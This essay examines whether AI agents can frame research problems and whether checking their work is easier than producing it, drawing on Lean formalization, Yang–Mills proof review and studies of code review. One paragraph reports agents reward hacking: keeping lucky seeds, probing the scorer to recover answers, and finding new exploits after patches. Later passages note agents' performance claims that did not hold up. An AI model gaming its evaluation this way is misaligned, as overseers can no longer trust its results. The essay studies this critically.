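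The models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings on a forum. Within five days they reached 0.97. This took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000. Agents also succeeded in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

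The contest was uneven because the people tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Even so, the gap is very large, and the agents decided for themselves what to try next. Greenblatt's agents did this badly on AI research that people had already optimised well. The agents here started from a week's work by two people, which probably left more improvements to find.

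The agents progressed faster and further when each started from a different research direction. Without assigned directions, they soon converged on a few approaches, such as letting the strong model learn from its own predictions. Wen and colleagues supplied the directions and kept them vague. Progress was much worse when they had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Claude's ideas clustered in the same few areas, and many that sounded principled did not work.

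The specific ideas differed from the vague directions in more than where they came from, so this does not show that people choose directions better than AI does. The agents may have needed only variety. Wen and colleagues think it debatable whether this kind of research needs taste or just diversity. Researchers could test whether people choose better by giving one team of agents vague directions written by people, and another team equally vague directions written by a model.

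The agents also resorted to reward hacking. They tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. They worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. When the models were supposed to judge whether a piece of code was correct, agents ran the code instead, which made both the teacher and the student unnecessary. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they patched the test, the agents found others.

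The best method also worked on mathematics and programming data that the agents had not used to develop it. Another good method worked on the mathematics data but not on the programming data. The researchers then tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production systems. The method improved the result by half a point, which could be chance. The researchers suspect that they applied it badly, but they also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked with.

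Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. People had to find a problem with a usable score, choose data that was hard to cheat on, and keep repairing the test. These tasks are all part of framing the problem, and here the agents undermined that work more than they helped with it.

### Famous problems and new ones

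Mathematics has the most striking record of AI solving problems that people had framed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had settled 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. But problems rank high on this list because mathematicians have long thought them worth discussing, so the count is strong evidence about how well AI can solve problems and very little evidence about whether it can choose a good one.

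In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners objected to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. Mathematicians often value a hard problem for the ideas they have to develop to solve it, so a proof that settled the question but taught them nothing would not achieve that goal.

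Writing a long proof also takes some framing, because the writer has to find intermediate statements worth proving. But the writer can judge those statements by whether they help prove the final theorem, while someone who proposes a new problem has no such test.

Computers posed problems that mathematicians valued long before language models existed. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz, a mathematician at the University of Houston, wrote a program called Graffiti that proposed conjectures about networks. One was that the average distance between two points in a connected network is never greater than the size of the largest set of points with no direct links to one another. The graph theorist Fan Chung proved it in 1988. Fajtlowicz supplied much of the judgement himself, because he had decided which quantities the program should compare and how it should discard dull conjectures. A current model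 could produce thousands of conjectures, but it is harder to pick out the few that are worth a year's work.

### What would count as evidence

A blind comparison with experienced freelancers would be a convincing test of whether agents can fill in missing information. Real clients would answer questions from both and then choose between the finished results. If clients chose the agents' work at least as often as the freelancers', and the agents had asked no more questions, agents would be as good as people at completing a task description. Some of the jobs should depend on a rule the client forgot to mention, since agents have done worst on those.

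AI's choice of research problems should be tested by what the research leads to, and such a test is more practical when projects are cheap to carry out. A funder could collect 50 proposals from researchers and 50 from an AI system, hide their origins, and have the same agents carry out all of them, including those that reviewers would have rejected. Several years later, specialists who still didn't know which proposals came from AI could judge what the field had learned from each. If the AI system's proposals did at least as well as the researchers', that would show that AI can choose research problems. The system should also have to write each project's success criteria in advance, because a bad way of scoring results would lead to cheating like that in Wen's experiment, even if the topic were good.

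Businesses could get an answer sooner. A chain with 40 shops could let an agent choose the next project in 20 randomly picked shops, let managers choose in the other 20, and compare the results after a year. With so few shops, it could detect only a large difference. The owner would also have to decide beforehand whether to compare profits, returning customers or something else, and the experiment would not test whether an agent could make that choice well.

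## Is checking a result easier than producing it?

Delegating a task saves time only if checking the result takes less work than doing the task. The worker with the eight-hour task saved time because a two-hour check caught every mistake. If the check had taken more than 5.9 hours, she would have finished sooner by doing the task herself, even though the agent succeeded four times in five. The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and John Wentworth disagree about how often checking takes that much work, and much of the argument about delegating work to AI depends on the answer.

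### Christiano and Wentworth

In 2022 Christiano disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubted that people could tell good AI-written safety research from bad. Christiano thought experience in research and development showed that verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea that they could never have had. Physicists can confirm that quantum mechanics explains their observations far more easily than they could have invented it. An engineer can test a quantum computer without knowing how to build one. Christiano thought the same was true of philosophy, though he had less objective evidence there.

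He attached conditions to some of these examples. For software, he assumed that the buyer could try the program, get clear explanations and have the programmers write good tests. For machine learning papers, he thought readers usually need more data than the paper contains, such as an independent replication. His claim is therefore mostly about work that comes with evidence, which somebody has to produce.

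Wentworth denies that checking a result is generally easier than producing it. He argues that in most fields the hard part is knowing which questions to ask, and that people without the expertise to do the work usually don't know what to ask either. Someone who knows nothing about hacking can see whether a hack works, but may not think to ask whether another programmer could understand the code or change it later. He adds that clear examples are rare because people seldom notice what they failed to check.

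In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth names this question as the main difference between his view of AI and Christiano's. One of his examples is the single-hose portable air conditioner. It blows indoor air out of the window, so warm air leaks in from outside to replace it. The buyer feels a cold breeze and may never find out how much better another design would have cooled the room. Wentworth accepts that people can easily outsource whatever they can easily verify, but he worries about properties that are hard to verify, which may include the ones that matter most. A comment on the post describes the dispute as very testable, though someone would have to investigate many products in depth to test it.

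Part of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how many mistakes a check has to catch. Suppose 20 papers in 100 contain a serious mistake, and reviewers find 16 of them in a tenth of the time the papers took to produce. If the journal rejects those 16, four of the remaining 84 are still wrong. A journal can accept that, and Christiano could fairly call the reviewing easy. But if these were 84 programs for calculating drug doses, a hospital could not accept four bad ones, and finding them might take longer than writing the programs did.

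### What complexity theory shows

People who expect checking to be easy often appeal to computer science. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, uses the standard example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second. Even for a number as small as 8,051, finding the smallest factor, 83, by trying each prime in turn takes 23 divisions, while checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication.

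*NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For example, the answer to "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90?" is yes, and 83 is the proof. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the length of the proof and the time to check it grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve that quickly without being given a proof. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems are much harder to solve than to check.

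As Wentworth points out, NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, so the theory doesn't show how many of the jobs people want done are in NP. Being in NP also guarantees a short proof only when the answer is yes. If a courier claims that one van can visit 40 addresses in under 100 kilometres, the shop manager can add up the distances on his route. But if he claims that no such route exists, there is no known kind of short proof that he could always give her.

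Other jobs fall outside NP because nobody has stated them precisely. Most people could not write down exactly what makes one refrigerator better than another. If they could, and a computer could quickly score a refrigerator by those criteria, it could score every refrigerator in the shop and pick the best, so choosing would be about as easy as checking.

A claim that a program never misbehaves on any input is harder still to check, because it covers infinitely many cases. In a few minutes, a programmer can write a program that tries every combination of positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ with exponents $n \geq 3$ and stops if it finds $a^n + b^n = c^n$. The program never stops, but proving that means proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. Wentworth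 used this as his counterexample, because writing a program that stops is trivial by comparison.

Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to almost any question about what programs do, such as whether a program ever deletes a customer's order. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, proves a version for the tools that programmers use to examine code. It also makes precise the common belief that finding true claims about a program is harder than checking proposed ones. So checking can be easier than finding even when neither has a general procedure.

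These impossibility results concern a checker who has to accept every program that works and reject every one that doesn't, but an employer can refuse work she cannot follow. One reply to Wentworth compared this to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches high. If the pile is 6.0000001 inches high, the customer can ask for more sand instead of finding a better ruler. Similarly, the employer can ask for a program whose main loop runs exactly 1,000 times, which obviously stops. This works well when a simple version exists, but it doesn't help if the only fast search algorithm anyone can find is one that nobody understands.

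A dishonest programmer could also write code that only looks simple. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike argues that confirming a bug is much easier than finding it, so people could rely on another AI to point out possible bugs. In one contest, programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and a defender of Christiano's view found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone had explained them. Sceptics reply that a flaw too subtle for people to recognise even after an explanation would not appear in anyone's list of examples. An experiment could avoid this problem by planting increasingly subtle flaws and measuring whether people need one hour, ten or a hundred to confirm them.

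### A theorem about numbers that don't exist

Errors can survive checking even in mathematics, which should be the best case because a proof either works or doesn't. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map for eleven years before someone refuted it. Proof assistants such as Lean can now rule out this kind of mistake, apart from rare bugs in the assistants. A person or an AI writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in a formal language, and a program checks every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that the hard part for people is rewriting the proof in this language, because Lean requires even the steps that any human reader would skip.

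Lean certifies that a formal statement follows from its assumptions. It cannot certify that the statement means what its author intended. Suppose a mathematician believes that every odd prime is the sum of two squares. She has noticed that 5 = 1 + 4 and 13 = 4 + 9, but she is wrong, since 3 is not such a sum. While writing the claim for Lean, she adds that the prime is greater than 2 and types "even" instead of "odd":

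$$\forall n\;\bigl(n \text{ prime} \wedge n \text{ even} \wedge n > 2\bigr) \rightarrow \exists a, b\;\; n = a^2 + b^2.$$

Lean will accept a proof of this because no number meets the hypothesis. If $n$ is even, it is divisible by 2, and the only prime divisible by 2 is 2 itself, but $n$ must be greater than 2. The same argument proves that no such number is the sum of two squares. She now has a certified theorem and a false belief about odd primes, and she could have caught the slip by asking for one number that meets the hypothesis.

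Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but omits the condition that the numbers be positive. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. Nobody can prove it, so people soon notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean accepts the proof.

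A formal proof can also be correct but prove less than a reader assumes. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without formal proofs "could have issues", and OpenAI has since retracted three such papers because of a sign error. But according to Xena, of the 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture about algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper had Lean code could easily be misled.

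*What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) compared Anthropic's formal proof with the papers it draws on. The final statement was the right one, but some intermediate results were narrower than the published versions or used different definitions. These differences matter to a reader who wants to know whether the published papers are correct, but not to one who only wants to know that Fermat's theorem is true.

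Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, make a similar point about OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. They show that its formal proof does not correspond to the written one, so the computer check does not establish that the written argument is correct. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, even harder than deciding whether programs stop. Like Turing's result, this is about handling every possible case, so a careful translator may still succeed with most of the texts people write.

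### What the Yang–Mills committee checked

The most prominent test of these problems came in physics. Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* sets out the problem of putting it on a firm mathematical footing, and there is a million-dollar prize for solving it. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that the theory exists in four dimensions, which is half of the problem. It gave the material to a committee of five outside experts, including Arthur Jaffe. The written proof was 1,147 pages long (Lausson, 2026, *1 147 pages d'une complexité « redoutable »*), and the committee declined to publish it before checking it.

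Lean had already checked the steps of the proof, so the committee concentrated on what those steps proved. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote on November 3, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that they were comparing the definitions and the problem statement with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and checking that the formal proof matched the written one.

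On November 25 Douglas and colleagues reported that OpenAI's first formal theorem was "a bit too weak". Its proof did not establish whether OpenAI had constructed Yang–Mills theory or something else. Similarly, a number proved to be odd may well be prime, but the proof doesn't show that it is. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, an omission no proof checker would have detected.

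Checking still seems to have been far easier than finding a proof, as Christiano would expect. Physicists had failed to solve the problem for decades, and five people checked OpenAI's first submission in about a month, though they had not yet assessed the rest of the material OpenAI sent them. But these five were among the few people qualified to notice that the theorem was too weak, which illustrates Wentworth's point about knowing what to ask. They also had to improve the specification after the work was done. The case doesn't show that people were needed for this, since nobody reported asking an AI to do the same.

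### Errors in the enormous theorem

Computer checking can also reveal what human checking missed. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of symmetry, much as primes are of whole numbers, and mathematicians spent decades proving that their list of these groups was complete. The proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in Lean in 24 days, producing about 43.1 million lines of code.

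The agents found many errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as typos, wrong table entries and missing hypotheses, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that its team had to resolve. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they used an alternative route. Specialists had relied on these articles for decades, so the case is good evidence that expert readers miss errors in long arguments. It also shows that a flawed proof can lead to a correct result, which makes the flaw harder to notice.

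According to Xena, anyone who wants to confirm that Axiom proved the right theorem still has to check about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. At 100 lines an hour, checking the definitions would take about 56 hours, which is a small job compared with the 43.1 million lines of proof.

Xena argues that, for now, the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works. This evidence catches some errors but not others. For example, every prime below 10 is 2, 3, 5 or 7. If someone types 8 in place of 7, the statement becomes false and can't be proved. But if someone adds 9 to the list, every prime below 10 is still on it, so the proof works even though 9 isn't prime. Likewise, a definition that left out a real group would have made the classification unprovable, but one that let in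 something extra might not have, unless the formal statement also rules out extra entries.

### Papers without a formal proof

Most mathematics still has no formal proof, so people have to check it by reading it. The First Proof Project's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) gives an idea of the effort involved. Five AI systems each attempted ten research problems whose human solutions were at most 12 pages long. Roughly 30 expert referees reviewed the answers over the course of a week, scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately.

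Few papers get that much attention. About 400 of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October came without any Lean code. If 30 referees together reviewed 50 papers a week, matching the benchmark's rate for answers, they would need about eight weeks to review those 400, even if the papers were no longer than the benchmark's answers.

A backlog like this can build up without papers becoming any harder to check. Suppose a paper once took its author 300 hours to write and three reviewers ten hours each to check, so that checking took a tenth as long as writing. If AI cuts the writing to 15 hours, checking still takes 30 hours, which is now twice as long as writing. Christiano compared checking with the effort people need to produce something, and that comparison becomes less relevant as AI makes production easier.

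### When checking is cheap

Checking is easy when the specification is complete. Fermat's theorem can be stated in one line, and anyone who reads Lean can see whether that line states it correctly. But few customers can write down everything they want from a piece of software, and stating it formally can take as much work as writing the program. The shop manager's criteria for the faster search were precise and quick to test, but they didn't cover the winter coats.

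Quick feedback also helps. An agent that learns of a mistake after a minute has a minute's work to redo, but if the manager learns from a two-week sales trial that the new ranking was a bad idea, the agent may have built two weeks of other changes on top of it. Even a mechanical check can be slow or need a lot of computing power at a large scale. The Xena post reports that an attempt to check Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's theorem ran out of memory, and that the check required a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores.

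Checking a result also depends on its errors being visible. A wrong factor gives the wrong product, and a search that is too slow fails the timing test. But nothing alerts the checker when no number meets a theorem's hypothesis, and customers seldom report that a search missed a product, because they never saw it. Better agents may make errors harder to find. Researchers who tested AI checkers on mathematics and general knowledge found that weak models' mistakes were easier to detect than those of strong models. A stronger agent could therefore make fewer mistakes in total but leave its employer with more work to find each one.

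Finally, checking takes much less effort when the producer isn't trying to make the work look right. Suppose a program has 1,000 files and a reviewer reads 100 of them at random. If careless mistakes affect 5 per cent of the files, she has a better than 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If someone has hidden a flaw in one file, her chance of reading that file is 10 per cent. This matters even when nobody intends harm. The agents in Wen's experiment looked for ways to raise their score, and some of the ways they found had nothing to do with solving the problem.

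Some checks work even when the producer is trying to cheat. The manager could check a factorisation from someone she distrusts completely, or a formal proof of a statement she wrote herself. But if that person told her that customers would like the new search, she would have to wait for the sales figures to find out.

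## What happens when people review code written by agents

Software teams rarely have anything as definite as a formal proof, so they rely on reading one another's code. A programmer proposes edits to a program by submitting a *pull request*. A colleague reads it, may ask for corrections, and then either merges it into the program or rejects it. Merging is a form of acceptance, because the team has to maintain whatever it merges. Public projects record these decisions, so researchers have better evidence about acceptance in software than in other fields.

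### Passing tests and being ready to merge

Most benchmarks for programming agents grade a change automatically, by whether it passes a set of tests. In August 2025 METR compared this kind of grading with human review of the same code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers, who decide what gets merged, had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38 per cent of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its changes, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. Of the four that had passed, all lacked adequate tests, three had poor documentation, and one got the main function wrong. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to repair a change that had passed, about a third of the time the original task took.

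Four changes is a small sample, and the readers did not maintain the projects. In March 2026 METR published a larger study with maintainers, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. Most of these changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged. METR did not tell them which changes were written by AI.

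The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model whose changes they accepted 34 per cent of the time therefore scored 50 per cent. After this adjustment, models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader, compared with 35 points lower without it. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58 per cent of tasks and satisfied a maintainer on about 23 per cent, or 33 per cent after the adjustment. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

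Maintainers rejected changes mainly because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, broke other parts of the program, or did not solve the problem despite passing the tests. The balance of these reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more functional faults that the tests had missed. Claude Opus 4 more often failed on quality alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models.

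METR warns against treating the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas the people who wrote the 47 human changes had usually been able to revise them. Better instructions might have fixed many of the problems with style. But the study was also lenient, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The changes were small too, with the human versions in the sample averaging about 17 lines.

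Maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted, although they rated the human changes as 90 per cent ready on average. Acceptance evidently depends a good deal on who is reviewing, and an agent that wrote exactly what people write would still face many rejections.

It is unclear whether the gap is growing. Scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from the grader, but the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a very wide margin of error, among models that were the best available when they came out. The gap narrowed in one of the three projects. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and much stronger models have come out since.

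The closest later test is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a programming agent. According to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a summary by another software company, more than 20 maintainers helped set the benchmark's criteria for merging code. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, met those criteria on 13.4 per cent of the hardest tasks. This suggests that newer models still struggled to meet maintainers' standards, but Cognition chose those tasks for their difficulty. Comparing the result with METR's would require a human baseline on the same tasks.

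### METR's trials of working speed

Developers normally revise an agent's code before anyone merges it, so the total time they need matters more than the agent's first attempt. METR measured this time in early 2025, in the randomised trial that Liang cites. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) recounts that 16 developers worked on 246 tasks and took 19 per cent longer on those where METR allowed AI, although they believed it had made them 20 per cent more productive. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) mentions, among the possible reasons, that the developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions and spent 9 per cent of their time cleaning up its code.

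People still cite this surprising result, but it concerns tools from early 2025. METR began a follow-up that August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and the newcomers took an estimated 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals ranged from a clear speedup to a 9 per cent slowdown.

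METR considers these figures unreliable because the developers who expected the most from AI avoided the trial. Some refused to do half their work without AI, even for pay, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20.

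A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take five hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each without it and two hours each with it. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 44, a saving of 45 per cent. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial will show no saving.

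Some participants also worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not say how long a task had taken. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated a 20 per cent speedup using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour AI. METR has since run a survey, but warns that people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities, a warning supported by the first trial.

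### Where developers' time goes

Writing code was a small part of a developer's job even before agents. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites surveys in which developers spent 11 to 16 per cent of the working week on it, and an observational study in which they spent 58 per cent of their time understanding programs. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents should take over reviewing, puts review at 10 to 15 per cent of working hours in large organisations. That is four to six hours of a 40-hour week. A reviewer who received twice as many changes and read them all as carefully as before would need eight to twelve hours.

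In a laboratory study, *Beyond the Prompt* (March 2026), Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen recorded the screens of ten experienced developers who used GitHub Copilot to add features to an unfamiliar program. On average, the developers spent about a fifth of the session watching the agent work. They spent 11 to 18 per cent writing prompts, depending on the group, and about 4 per cent browsing the source code, not counting time spent inspecting the agent's changes.

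One developer's solution passed 112 of the 136 tests, one of the better results, but the developer could not explain it and told the researchers, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." Another developer explained their solution well, though it passed only 31 tests. The developers who most often asked the agent to check its own work spent the least time running tests themselves. The study had only ten participants, so it does not show how common these habits are.

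Nobody seems to have timed specifying, waiting, reviewing and repairing separately in ordinary work. This is difficult partly because developers mix them together. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 sessions in which developers rarely specified a task fully at the start, and instead refined their requests as they went along. Another study it cites found that only 44 per cent of the code agents wrote survived into the saved version. Some of the rest was probably failed work, and some a low-effort way of finding out what the developer wanted.

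Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, has data on a much larger scale. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and list the decisions in each. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and what would count as done, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent. People may therefore be spending less of their time on repair, but the figure is a share of sessions rather than hours, and the analysis left out agents that run without anyone at the keyboard.

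Agents can also take up the time of people who never use them. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of one company, asked technical staff how many hours agents had saved them or added to their work. The question did not cover time spent on material that colleagues had produced with AI. If one programmer saved three hours and two reviewers each lost two, the survey would show a saving of three hours even though the company had lost one hour overall. Of the staff surveyed, 31 per cent said working with agents had increased their mental load and 51 per cent said it had reduced it.

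In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use agents. Half both agreed that agents had reduced their workload and found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. The activity most often rated this way, by 59 per cent of developers, was understanding and reviewing code they had not written.

### What a merge records

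Comparing the share of agents' pull requests that maintainers merge with the share for people can be very misleading, even though agents submit so much code that counting merges looks like an easy way to judge it. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) cites counts of more than 932,000 pull requests by agents across 116,000 public projects.

Agents can have a lower merge rate than people even when every project treats both alike, because agents may send more of their pull requests to projects that merge fewer of them. Suppose one project merges 90 per cent of all pull requests and another merges 40 per cent, whoever wrote them. If agents send 20 to the first and 80 to the second, and people send 80 to the first and 20 to the second, maintainers will merge 50 of the agents' hundred and 80 of the people's. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends comparing agents and people within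 the same project. It reports that changes made with agents were less likely to update a project's existing tests.

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) studied code that sets up servers and networks. It found that maintainers merged fewer pull requests from agents than from people in the same project when the agent's involvement was public, but there was no such gap when the involvement was not public. Maintainers may be stricter with code they know came from an agent, or developers may supervise an agent more closely when the work will appear under their own name.

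A merge doesn't show that the code works, either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that agents claimed had made a program faster. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, nine made no significant difference to the main workload or slowed it down. Most came with tests, but in 17 of 28 cases those tests also passed on the old code, so they could not have shown that the change helped. In a larger study, Banik also found that about 80 per cent of agents' edits to test files contained weak explicit checks of the program's behaviour, or none.

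METR's maintainers rejected code that had passed its tests, while the maintainers here merged code that did not match its description. Both errors can happen because reviewers judge code by reading it. They can easily spot clumsy code that way, but someone has to time a search to find out whether it is faster.

### How closely people look

The best evidence on what happens to review when agents write most of the code comes from a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. The company nearly reached its target in the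 tenth month, by which time it attributed about 90 per cent of its pull requests to AI.

The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. Automated tools soon reviewed more of them than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without commenting. But the share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, and so did later fixes. This is fairly reassuring about the code, and it suggests that METR's gap shrinks when developers can revise an agent's work before submitting it. It doesn't rule out unnoticed faults. For example, if a change was supposed to speed up a program but had no effect, nobody would have a reason to reverse it. The company paid for unlimited AI tools, so other firms may see smaller gains.

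*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents on public projects in 2025. Approvals rose from 30 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 37 per cent in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of pull requests written by people fell in the same projects over the same months, so the rise was not due to reviewers becoming more lenient in general.

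Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, since people who trusted agents for good reason would approve more but inspect just as closely. But it is hard to tell from comments how closely anyone inspected the code. Better code gives a reviewer less to comment on, and the agents' code may have improved because they were updated during 2025. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which suggests that better agents are not the whole explanation. However, reviewers may also have learned with experience which jobs to give the agents.

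A more direct way to test how carefully people review is to plant a fault and see who notices it. Anthropic did this with permission prompts, the requests an agent makes before it runs a command or changes a file. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers working on a programming task. Partway through, Anthropic replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

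The testers were not working on their own projects and had little at stake, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing the prompts with an automated check. Still, indifference alone doesn't easily explain the drop within a session, and real users often see far more than 50 prompts.

Real users approve 97 per cent of these requests. That rate is weak evidence of how carefully they review, because most commands are harmless and a perfectly attentive user might approve nearly all of them. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, which is more informative. They apparently think about what the agent intends to do and pay less attention to each step, which fits the division of decisions that Anthropic found in its sessions.

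People also become less likely to check each step as they gain experience. The Decoder reported on an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. Letting an agent run and stopping it when something looks wrong can be a sensible way to supervise it if the user can see the mistake in time, but by the time a user sees that an agent has deleted a database, it is too late.

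Reading code carefully does not seem to stop developers from approving agents' actions without a close look. In Wu's survey, 61 per cent of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could be chance. Developers who knew of security incidents involving agents did so more often than those who didn't. So did developers of systems whose failure could injure someone, for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reported habits, and the developers who know most about the risks may be more candid. But the survey gives no evidence that developers are more careful when the risks are greater.

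### A team that kept four jobs for people

*Problem Reductions at Scale* (Pan, An and Liu, 2026) describes how a small team and its agents built a library of *reductions*, which are methods for translating one hard problem into another. For example, an airline assigning crews to flights can use a reduction to turn its problem into one that existing software solves well. The team decided in advance which parts of the work people would do themselves. In about three months, it produced 265 reductions among 190 types of problem, in more than 170,000 lines of code.

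Agents wrote the code and reviewed it without anyone watching. Pan and colleagues list four responsibilities that "must remain with humans": choosing which reductions to add, verifying that the algorithms are correct, creating the standard examples, and authorising merges. A mathematician proposes a reduction in a conversation with an agent, and a maintainer checks the proposal before any coding starts. After the agents finish, a maintainer decides whether to merge the result. The mathematician then goes through the manual and the working program with the maintainer to catch misunderstandings.

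The examples matter because a faulty reduction can pass the automated tests if the chosen problems happen to avoid the fault. Each test uses the reduction to translate a small problem, solves the translated version, converts the answer back, and compares it with the answer from solving the original directly.

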